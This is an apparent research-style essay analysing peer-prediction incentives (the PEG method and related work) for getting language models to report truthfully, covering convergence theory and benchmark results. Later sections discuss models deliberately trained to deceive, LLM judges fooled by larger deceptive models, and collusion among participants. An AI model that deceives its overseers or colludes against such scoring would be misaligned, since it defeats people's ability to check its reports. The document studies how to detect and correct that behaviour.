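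The theorem does not extend to the determinant payment. Flipping every report in a batch leaves this payment unchanged, so honesty and flipping always earn equal total payments. A rule that treats strategies with equal totals equally must choose the two with equal probability. If the agent draws a new strategy for each question, its reports are independent of its signals, and it never becomes honest. PEG's discriminators can avoid this only because their initial policies are not neutral between honesty and flipping.

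Feng and colleagues also ran 400 simulations of 800 rounds for each of several learning rules. Agents that explored less settled sooner, though not in every comparison. According to the revised paper, these results do not verify the theorem. The simulations counted agents as settled if they ended on the same strategy, even an uninformative one. The code also made both signals "correct" no more often than it produced either kind of disagreement, which violates the theorem's condition on correlation.

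### Averages that settle while play circles

Even when low regret does constrain the average, the policies in use may never settle. Suppose Alice chooses x and Bob chooses y, both between −1 and 1, with utilities

u₁ = xy and u₂ = −xy

We can read x as 2p − 1, where p is Alice's probability of reporting "correct", and y as the same quantity for Bob. Alice gains by matching Bob, and Bob gains by differing from her. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each reports "correct" with probability 1/2.

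With very small steps, mirror descent changes the policies at the rates

dx/dt = (1 − x²)y and dy/dt = −(1 − y²)x

These equations keep (1 − x²)(1 − y²) constant. If Alice starts by reporting "correct" 90% of the time and Bob 50%, then x = 0.8, y = 0 and the constant is 0.36. Play cycles forever through (0.8, 0), (0, −0.8), (−0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), in that order.

The time averages of x and y both go to zero, their equilibrium value. Alice's log-odds change at the rate 2y and return to the same value after each loop, so the average of y over a loop is zero. Both players' total regret stays bounded, so their average regret goes to zero even though each player's probability of "correct" keeps swinging between 10% and 90%.

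This behaviour is typical of zero-sum games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that almost every path of regularised learning, a family that includes mirror descent, returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different regularisers. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) explains the result by analogy with physics. The total distance from equilibrium stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless system.

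In games generally, the long-run frequencies of no-regret play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions of choices from which no player would gain by committing to a single choice in advance. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) point out in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* that much less is known about the strategies players use in each round.

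### PEG's convergence theorem

Chen and colleagues claim to have settled this question for PEG. In Theorem 3, they state that the discriminators' policies converge with probability one to the game's unique Nash equilibrium if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t^p, with p between ½ and 1. This is last-iterate convergence, meaning the policies in use converge, not just their averages.

The proof uses an energy function, the sum of the discriminators' divergences from their equilibrium policies π*:

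E_t = Σ_i KL(π_i*‖π_{i,t})

Write g_{i,t} for discriminator i's gradient in round t. With the signs corrected, since they switch partway through the printed proof, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each mirror descent update satisfies E_{t+1} ≤ E_t − η_t G_t + Bη_t², where B is a constant and G_t = Σ_i g_{i,t} · (π_i* − π_{i,t}). G_t measures how strongly the gradients point towards the equilibrium.
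2. For some μ > 0, G_t is at least μ times the squared distance to the equilibrium.
3. Since p > ½, the sum of η_t² is finite, which limits the total increase in energy. The Robbins–Siegmund lemma, a standard result about quantities of this kind, then implies that E_t converges and that the sum of η_t times the squared distance is finite.
4. Since p < 1, the sum of η_t is infinite. The distance therefore cannot stay above any positive level, and the energy must converge to zero.

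For example, with η_t = 0.1/t^0.75, the squared learning rates sum to only 0.026, while the sum of the learning rates themselves reaches about 3.7 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. The experiments used a fixed rate of 0.1 for ten updates, so they do not follow the theorem's schedule.

The proof depends on step 2, which fails in the game with utilities xy and −xy, even though each player's utility is linear in its own policy and therefore concave, as Chen and colleagues assume. Alice contributes −xy to G_t and Bob contributes xy, so G_t is always zero. The energy is −½ log[(1 − x²)(1 − y²)], which stays constant with infinitely small steps and rises slightly with every finite step. A falling learning rate limits the rise but never brings the players closer to equilibrium.

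### Concavity for each agent and for the whole game

Chen and colleagues prove that a concave function's gradient is monotone, meaning that the slope in the direction of movement does not increase. They then treat the discriminators' combined gradients as strictly monotone. But concavity in an agent's own policy restricts only what happens when that agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs fixed.

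The game as a whole needs a stronger condition, which Rosen introduced as diagonal strict concavity. Let V(π) be the list of all the agents' gradients, each taken with respect to the agent's own policy. As *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) explains, Rosen's condition makes V strictly monotone. For any two different combinations of policies π and π′,

[V(π) − V(π′)] · (π − π′) < 0

In each game below, both utilities are concave in the player's own number. Δx and Δy are the differences between two points.

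| Utilities | Left-hand side of the condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| xy and −xy | 0 | Play circles |
| 2xy − x²/2 and 2xy − y²/2 | 4ΔxΔy − Δx² − Δy² | Three equilibria |
| xy/2 − x²/2 and xy/2 − y²/2 | ΔxΔy − Δx² − Δy² | One equilibrium |

Only the last game satisfies Rosen's condition, because each player's own curvature outweighs its influence on the other player. The game with utilities xy and −xy is monotone but not strictly monotone. *On the Variational Interpretation of Mirror Play in Monotone Games* (2024) finds the same contrast in continuous time. Averages of play converge in monotone games, while play itself converges exponentially fast if the game is strongly monotone.

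The determinant payment fails Rosen's condition even when both discriminators are nearly honest. If two discriminators each have one reporting strategy, each expects a payment of c d₁²d₂², where c is the payment when both are honest. The slope of this payment with respect to either d₁ or d₂ is 2c when d₁ = d₂ = 1 and 1.46c when d₁ = d₂ = 0.9. The left-hand side of the condition is therefore 2 × 0.54c × 0.1 = 0.11c, which is positive. This happens because the slope gets steeper as the discriminators approach honesty, while Rosen's condition requires it to flatten.

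Nor can the full game satisfy the condition, because Rosen's condition allows only one equilibrium and PEG also has flipped and uninformative ones.

The energy argument could still work with a weaker condition, variational stability, which requires only that G_t be positive away from the equilibrium. *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (2016) gives an example of a game that satisfies it without being monotone. According to *Agentic Markets* (2025), if the condition holds everywhere, no-regret learning converges from any starting point, and if it holds only near an equilibrium, learning converges from nearby. For two discriminators under the determinant payment,

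G = 2c d₁d₂²(1 − d₁) + 2c d₁²d₂(1 − d₂)

This is positive whenever d₁ and d₂ are both between 0 and 1, so discriminators that start on the honest side may still converge to honesty.

### A narrower result that holds

The following argument is not in Chen and colleagues' paper. It assumes that each discriminator uses one reporting strategy for the whole batch and updates it with exact expected payments.

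Let c_ij be the payment that discriminators i and j would each expect from their shared tables if both were honest. Then i's expected payment is Σ_j c_ij d_i²d_j². Now define

Φ = the sum of c_ij d_i²d_j² over all pairs of discriminators

If only i changes its strategy, Φ changes by exactly as much as i's payment, because the pairs without i are unaffected. A game with such a function is called a potential game. When the discriminators adjust their strategies to raise their own payments, they are all increasing Φ, so with small enough steps their strategies cannot cycle.

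To see where they end up, write C_i for what honesty would earn i against its current peers, which is Σ_j c_ij d_j². One mirror descent update multiplies i's odds of misreporting either signal by

exp(−2η d_i C_i)

Suppose every discriminator starts with a + b < 1, so that d_i is positive, and has an informative peer, so that C_i is positive. All the misreporting odds then fall, which raises every d_i and therefore every C_i, so the next update reduces the odds by a larger factor. If the learning rates have an infinite sum, as they do when the rate is fixed, every probability of misreporting goes to zero. This holds even if all the discriminators update at once, and no step has to be small.

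The running example has three discriminators and eight questions in two equal groups. If each discriminator starts by misreporting 20% of its signals and the learning rate is 0.1, the misreporting rate falls to 11% after five updates, 2.8% after ten and 0.03% after twenty.

This convergence is local, meaning it depends on the starting point. A discriminator that starts with a + b > 1 converges to flipping its signals by the same argument, and one with a + b = 1 never moves. If two of the three discriminators start by misreporting 20% of their signals and the third starts at 80%, the third ends up flipping its signals and loses no payment, and the majority vote's accuracy is 70.4% instead of 89.6%.

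### Sampled payments and separate policies

PEG estimates its gradients from sampled reports, and noise in these estimates could push a discriminator across the line a + b = 1. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) studies noisy learning in finite games, where each player has a finite list of choices. It finds that an equilibrium is stable under regularised learning if and only if it is strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone earns less. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) proves the same equivalence for a continuous-time model with noise, and also that play can converge only to pure equilibria.

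Joint honesty is not a strict equilibrium in PEG, because a discriminator loses nothing by flipping its reports while the others stay honest. These theorems do not apply directly to the reporting strategies above, because the determinant payment is quadratic in a discriminator's own probabilities, while expected payoffs in a finite game are linear in a player's own probabilities. The theorems would apply if each discriminator drew one pure strategy for the whole batch, and joint honesty would then be unstable.

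Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that a set of strategies attracts nearby play exactly when it is closed under better replies, meaning that when everyone plays within the set, no player can do at least as well by choosing a strategy outside it. Honesty and flipping together form such a set, because uninformative reports earn nothing against peers that are honest or flipped. Learning that starts nearby would therefore eliminate uninformative reports but would not choose between honesty and flipping.

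PEG's actual policies are separate for each question, which changes the game again. We can treat each discriminator's decision on each question as a separate player with two choices. Payoffs are then linear, so the game is finite. It is still a potential game, because two discriminators always receive the same payoff from their shared tables.

As counted earlier, there are 196 lists of labels on which the discriminators could agree for eight questions. Each list is a strict equilibrium of this game, because changing a single report lowers the payment. By the theorems on noisy learning, each is also stable and attracts play that starts close enough to it. PEG's policies may well converge in the last iterate, but they can converge to a shared set of errors.

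### Choosing an equilibrium with entropy

If a game has several equilibria, the designer can change the payoffs so that only one remains. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *DICE* for groups of language models that have to coordinate. They argue that such groups are often unstable because nothing determines which of several self-consistent ways of working together the models will adopt.

A different notion of regret compares the agents' total welfare with that of a reference equilibrium. Suppose a game has two equilibria whose welfare differs by Δ, and the agents are in the worse one with probability at least p₀ in every round. Their regret under this definition then grows by at least p₀Δ per round. Regret in the usual sense can be zero even then, because no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone.

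In PEG, three discriminators that always report "correct" would have no regret in the usual sense, but with four questions their welfare would be 3 × 0.0648 = 0.19 per round lower than that of honest ones. Three flipped discriminators would have no regret of either kind, because they earn as much as honest ones.

Xie and colleagues add a bonus to each agent's payoff, equal to a temperature α times the entropy of its policy. An agent's best response is to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/α). Their coupling constant measures how far the agents' influence on each other can violate monotonicity. If the lowest temperature exceeds this constant, the game satisfies a strong form of Rosen's condition and has exactly one regularised equilibrium. Under some further smoothness conditions, mirror descent converges to this equilibrium at a geometric rate, and the total welfare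 regret relative to it stays bounded however long the agents learn.

They illustrate this with a game in which two players earn 1 each if both choose left, 0.7 each if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. There are three equilibria at low temperatures, but the two worse ones disappear at about α = 0.261. Solving the best-response equation at that temperature shows that each player chooses left 97.5% of the time and earns about 0.95. At higher temperatures, the players randomise more and earn less. The regret bound does not include this loss because it compares the agents with the regularised equilibrium, not the best original one.

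The temperature condition is hard to check in large systems. Xie and colleagues estimated the coupling constant for two language models playing a text version of the card game Hanabi, and the temperature exceeded that constant after about 20 iterations. The estimate would have taken too much computation on their larger benchmarks, so they monitored how far the policies moved instead. They acknowledge that this does not prove there is a unique equilibrium.

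Entropy can select the better equilibrium in the left–right game because the two outcomes have different payoffs. If both had a payoff of 1, the only equilibrium at temperatures above 0.5 would be for both players to choose left or right with equal probability. PEG's honest and flipped equilibria have the same symmetry. Flipping every discriminator's reporting strategy changes neither the payments nor the entropies, so flipping any regularised equilibrium gives a regularised equilibrium. If there is only one, flipping must leave it unchanged, so every discriminator must report each label with probability ½ whatever its signal. A temperature high enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium would therefore make the reports uninformative.

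A penalty for moving away from the initial policy, like the one in the consensus game, breaks this symmetry, but it selects the honest equilibrium only if the discriminators start out more honest than not. Suppose the three discriminators start by misreporting 20% of their signals, with eight questions per batch, and the penalty for each signal is 1.1 times the KL divergence between a discriminator's current reporting probabilities and its initial ones. The only equilibrium is then one in which each discriminator misreports 0.4% of its signals. With a penalty weight of 0.7, there would still be an equilibrium in which all three mostly flip their reports. If the discriminators had started by misreporting 80% of their signals, the only equilibrium at a weight of 1.1 would have them misreporting 99.6%.

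## What the experiments measured

PEG's policies could converge to true labels or to a shared set of errors, and the theory doesn't determine which will happen with real language models. Experiments could measure whether the labels become more accurate, whether the reward withstands a discriminator that deliberately misreports, or whether regret falls and the policies converge. None of these results implies the others. For example, discriminators that copy one well-informed peer become more accurate without being honest, and discriminators can have zero regret when they agree on false labels.

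### The PEG experiments

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with the settings described earlier: a Qwen generator, three discriminators (one of them the same Qwen model), eight questions per game and ten updates. The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain science questions, MMLU covers subjects from the humanities to engineering, and GPQA has 448 very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

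They compared PEG with four ways in which a single model can choose among the possible answers:

- **Generative ranking** picks the answer that the model is most likely to give when asked for a correct one.
- **Discriminative ranking** picks the answer that the model is most likely to label "correct".
- **Mutual information ranking** multiplies these two probabilities and picks the answer with the highest product.
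- **Equilibrium ranking** uses the discriminator's policy after the consensus game.

For each method, the three discriminator models chose answers separately and then took a majority vote. The table compares the best of these votes with PEG's vote. It also gives the best result any one discriminator achieved alone before the game, using discriminative ranking.

| Benchmark | Best baseline vote | Best single discriminator before PEG | PEG vote |
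|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-Easy** | 88.61% | 90.43% | 91.78% |
| **ARC-Challenge** | 78.03% | 82.91% | 87.01% |
| **MMLU** | 59.98% | 62.72% | 70.73% |
| **GPQA** | 18.08% | 17.41% | 22.54% |

PEG had the highest accuracy on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe the improvement on ARC-Challenge and MMLU as more than 10%. The difference is 10.75 percentage points on MMLU and 8.98 on ARC-Challenge, so the ARC-Challenge improvement exceeds 10% only as a proportion of the baseline's accuracy. Chen and colleagues give one accuracy per method, without margins of error or repeated runs.

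The baseline votes are easy to beat because two of the three voters are weak. On ARC-Challenge with discriminative ranking, Qwen alone scored 82.91%, while the other two models scored 57.18% and 59.83%. The majority vote scored 70.68%, which is worse than Qwen alone. We would expect it to score 74.5% if the models' errors were independent and a vote needed two correct choices to succeed.

Qwen alone would have beaten every baseline vote on three of the four benchmarks. PEG's lead over Qwen is 1.35 points on ARC-Easy, 4.10 on ARC-Challenge and 8.01 on MMLU. Someone without an answer key would not know that Qwen was the best discriminator, but a few dozen labelled questions would usually reveal a gap of 23 points.

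Chen and colleagues also compare PEG with larger, older models. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA with 65 billion parameters scored 56.0% and PaLM with 540 billion scored 53.0%. But all three discriminators already scored higher than both models before the game started, so this comparison reflects progress in language models more than the effect of PEG.

### Below chance on GPQA

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. PEG answered 101 of the 448 questions correctly, or 22.54%. The standard error for guessing on that many questions is about 2 percentage points, so PEG's result is consistent with guessing.

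The discriminators' initial scores, between 15.18% and 17.41%, are harder to explain because they are about four standard errors below chance. The wrong options may have been especially plausible, or the scoring may have counted ties and unusable responses as errors. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the cause.

The rise from 18.08% to 22.54% is weak evidence that PEG improves judgment on hard questions, because replacing every answer with a random choice would have raised accuracy by more. The evidence that PEG helps comes from the other three benchmarks, where the models start with a good deal of correct information.

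### Where the improvement came from

The individual discriminators changed much more than the comparison of votes suggests.

| Discriminator | ARC-Challenge before | ARC-Challenge after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 82.91% | 85.04% | 62.72% | 68.19% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 57.18% | 86.15% | 42.38% | 69.04% |
| **deepseek-llm-7b-chat** | 59.83% | 85.98% | 46.23% | 68.71% |

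In Chen and colleagues' figures for ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, Qwen started as the strongest discriminator and finished slightly behind the others. They write that Qwen started as the weakest and became the most accurate, but that description fits DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gained 29 points on ARC-Challenge without retraining.

One explanation is that PEG helped this model express knowledge it already had. Chen and colleagues favour this view, writing that PEG elicits the models' "latent capabilities". The initial test may have understated what the model could do. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the discriminator prompt told it to respond only with the letter A or B.

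The other explanation is that the model's policy learned the right labels from its peers. Chen and colleagues also mention this explanation and describe "cross-agent learning", in which each model aligns with confident signals from the others.

The reported computing times help to decide between these explanations. Extracting the initial probabilities took about 10 minutes for 1,000 questions on a large graphics processor. The PEG updates then took less than 20 seconds for the datasets on a smaller processor. At the speed of the initial extraction, 20 seconds would be enough for only about 33 questions, so the updates must have used stored probabilities rather than running the language models again.

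After the initial extraction, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could not reason about a question again. Its policy could change only through the payments, which depend on its peers' reports. Its own knowledge still mattered, because a policy that starts nearly undecided needs only a small update to switch answers. But the peers' reports determined the direction of each update, which favours the second explanation and fits the earlier calculation that the payment rewards copying. The three discriminators also finished within about one point of each other on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, as we would expect if they had come to share most of their labels.

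Copying Qwen would not fully explain the result, since all three discriminators ended up more accurate than Qwen was at the start. They must have combined information from several models. A simple way is to average the initial probabilities. Suppose an answer is right and the three discriminators give "correct" probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45. Their majority vote is "incorrect", but the average is 0.62, which favours "correct". Mirror descent has a similar effect, because a confident policy takes more updates to reverse than an uncertain one.

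None of Chen and colleagues' baselines averages probabilities across models. Adding such a baseline would require no new runs of the language models. If the average also reached about 87% on ARC-Challenge, PEG's advantage would come from pooling the models' confidence, and the determinant payment would be unnecessary.

### How to separate the explanations

Two changes to the experiment would help, but Chen and colleagues' preprint includes neither. In both the preprint and their conference abstract, the empirical evidence is benchmark accuracy.

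The first change is to run the same update loop with a plain agreement reward, giving each discriminator 1 point for every report that matches a peer's. If accuracy rose by as much, the determinant payment would not explain the improvement. The consensus game baseline does not test this, because it rewards agreement between a generator and a discriminator based on the same model, so no information passes between different models during the game.

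The two payments should differ most when the labels are unbalanced. Under the agreement reward, a discriminator gains by reporting "correct" whenever its peer is more than 50% likely to report "correct". Under the determinant payment, with positive expected determinants, it gains only when that probability is above the peer's average on the group's other questions. If a peer gives "correct" a probability of 0.7 on one question and averages 0.9 on the others, the agreement reward favours reporting "correct" and the determinant payment favours "incorrect". In a batch where the peers label half the answers "correct", both payments would favour the same report on almost every question. An experiment that used only balanced batches could therefore miss a real difference between the payments.

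The second change is to score the discriminators on questions that were not in the game, without showing them their peers' reports. PEG cannot currently do this because it stores a separate policy for each question and so has none for a new one. A designer could instead use the payments to fine-tune the models' weights. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still scored about 86% on new ARC-Challenge questions, it would have learned to use its own knowledge, whereas a fall back to about 57% would mean that its peers had supplied the answers.

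A result between the two would be harder to interpret, since fine-tuning can also teach a model how to handle the prompt format. Training a control model on random payments would show how much of the improvement came from practice with the format.

### What the batch-size test adds

When Chen and colleagues varied the batch size from 4 to 15 questions, accuracy differed by at most 3 percentage points on ARC-Easy and MMLU, 4 on GPQA and 5 on ARC-Challenge.

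This stability is surprising, because the payment should have a much weaker effect in small batches. In the earlier example, a discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 0.1 on one question, while both its peers give it 0.9 on that question and 0.5 on the others. With eight questions, ten updates raise the discriminator's probability to 0.60. With four questions, each group has only one other question to compare with, and the expected determinant of the other group falls from 1.08 to 0.18. The gain from reporting "correct" therefore falls from 2.59 to 2 × 0.18 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.144, and ten updates raise the probability only to 0.11.

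If the discriminators behaved like this example, PEG should have had almost no effect with four questions. It did have an effect, perhaps because the real determinants were larger, the noisy gradient estimates produced larger steps, or the code rescaled the payments. Measuring how far the policies moved at each batch size would distinguish between these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues report only the final accuracy.

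### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

The PEG experiments did not include a discriminator that deliberately misreported. One illustration in the paper shows a discriminator changing its labels after stating "I need to report truthfully", but the algorithm only adjusts probabilities. Chen and colleagues do not report the payments, so their results cannot show whether honest discriminators earned more than dishonest ones would have.

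Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on models that had been made deceptive on purpose. Their method has participants, which answer questions, and experts, which are language models that estimate probabilities. To score one participant's answer (the source), an expert estimates how likely another participant's answer (the target) is, first without seeing the source and then after seeing it:

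score = log P(target | source) − log P(target)

The score is log 2 = 0.69 if the source raises the expert's probability for the target from 0.2 to 0.4, and −0.69 if the source lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1. The method adds up these scores over all targets and experts. It rewards the experts with a logarithmic scoring rule, so an expert does best by giving its honest probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues' conference slides illustrate the idea that someone with more information can predict the answers of someone with less. Their example asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. The right answer is 4, although the obvious one is 3. People who know the right answer can guess that many others will say 3, while people who say 3 are unlikely to predict that others will say 4.

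However, the score does not fully capture this asymmetry. With an ideal expert, it equals

log [P(source, target) / (P(source) × P(target))]

which stays the same if the source and target trade places. Two participants therefore earn equal amounts from each other, just as two PEG discriminators do from their shared tables. A better-informed participant can earn more only by being more closely related to the rest of the group, or because the expert's probabilities are not ideal.

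The guarantee also differs from PEG's. Qiu and colleagues state that if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. They do not claim that honesty is a dominant strategy. Different models are unlikely to share exactly the same beliefs, so a second theorem allows beliefs to vary. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no one can gain more than ε by deviating.

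The formula can require many participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer can change the log probability of another by at most 1, and different agents' log probabilities for an answer also differ by at most 1. For ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance that the guarantee holds, the formula requires about 1,470 of each. This condition is sufficient, so a smaller group might also work, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the training experiment, which had four participants.

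Those participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, Qiu and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They used 120,000 such pairs for direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The expert was not fine-tuned and had 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as the model it helped train.

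Training on these pairs recovered most of the truthfulness the model had lost in its earlier deceptive training. The small expert's peer prediction scores worked better than having a language model grade the answers directly, even one with 7 billion parameters.

This experiment gives better evidence about deception than the PEG results, because Qiu and colleagues know which models had received deceptive training. It also changes the model's weights, so the improvement does not depend on a stored policy for each question. But the deceptive model did not choose its lies to earn a high score. A strategic participant would look for false answers that help an expert predict the other participants' answers, and a lie that many participants share could be such an answer.

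The experiment also does not test whether repeated learning leads to the honest equilibrium. The training pairs were fixed in advance, so the participants could not adapt to each other's new behaviour, and the expert did not learn either. The result supports the narrower claim that the scores separate truthful answers from deceptive ones well enough to be useful for training.

### Detecting deception in larger models

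Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to evaluate models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, on questions from 85 domains. They compared how well the scores and a language model acting as a judge predicted whether a model was honest.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, which they call an inverse scaling property, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. A judge has to decide whether an answer is convincing, which a stronger model can exploit, while a peer prediction expert only has to estimate how one answer bears on another.

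The result doesn't carry over easily to PEG. The advantage that Qiu and colleagues found appears when the capability gap is large, but PEG's generator and discriminators all have about 7 billion parameters. PEG's discriminators also judge the answers directly, so they correspond to the judge in this comparison. The determinant payment rewards related judgments, but it does not make a discriminator harder to fool.

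Collusion remains an open problem for both methods. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group of participants to make collusion harder, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They list resistance to collusion as future work, along with training the sources, targets and experts together. Training all three together would test the equilibrium theorem more closely, because each could then respond to changes in the others.

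### Summaries and self-training

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2026), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply peer prediction to search and answer systems that combine several texts into one response. The agents here are the sources, some of which may contain false or manipulative content. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, works as follows:

1. A language model drafts a summary, and the system breaks it into individual claims.
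2. The system determines each source's position on every claim.
3. A multi-task peer prediction payment scores the sources, rewarding informative agreement between them.
4. The system removes unreliable sources and writes the summary again.

Jiang and colleagues prove that truthful reporting maximises a source's utility under their conditions, and report that the method improves factual accuracy and robustness while keeping the text fluent. These improvements in accuracy and robustness are evidence that the filter removes bad sources. The incentive theorem also implies that publishers would write more truthfully if they knew how the system scored them. Testing that would require observing how publishers change their texts in response to the scores.

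This method rewards publishers with exposure, so a high score can bring them readers. In PEG, the determinant payment affects a language model only if a learning rule turns it into an update.

*Peer Predictive Self Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses such a rule to change models' weights. Several models answer a mathematical question, and the method combines their responses into an aggregate answer. It then measures how informative each response is about the aggregate. Updates are small for responses that already agree with the aggregate and larger for those that are less informative or conflict with it.

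On three mathematical benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. It also reduced the gap between how well the models generate answers and how well they check them by 26 to 40%. The accuracy gains are far smaller than the 26 to 29 points that PEG's two weaker discriminators gained on ARC-Challenge, although the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The method shares PEG's main risk, which is that if the aggregate is wrong, the models that disagree with it receive the largest corrections, including any that were right.

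### Measuring regret and convergence

Chen and colleagues prove theorems about regret and convergence but do not report a measurement of either. Higher accuracy after ten updates does not show that regret is low, because regret depends on the payments and not on the answer key. At ten rounds, their regret bound is too loose to rule out even the worst possible regret.

Regret would be easy to measure in PEG. With eight questions, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible lists of labels. If the peers' policies and the other label probabilities are held fixed, the expected payment is linear in each label probability, so one of these lists always does as well as the best fixed policy. A researcher could record the peers' policies in every round, calculate the total each list would have earned against them, and subtract the discriminator's actual total expected payment from the highest of these totals.

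Testing for convergence would require longer runs. Since ten updates take less than 20 seconds, 1,000 should take about half an hour on the same processor. The researcher could check whether the policies stop changing, then repeat the runs from different starting points, including some where one or more discriminators begin by flipping their reports. Comparing the final labels with both the initial judgments and the answer key would show how often the discriminators settled on honest reports and how often they settled on a shared mistake.
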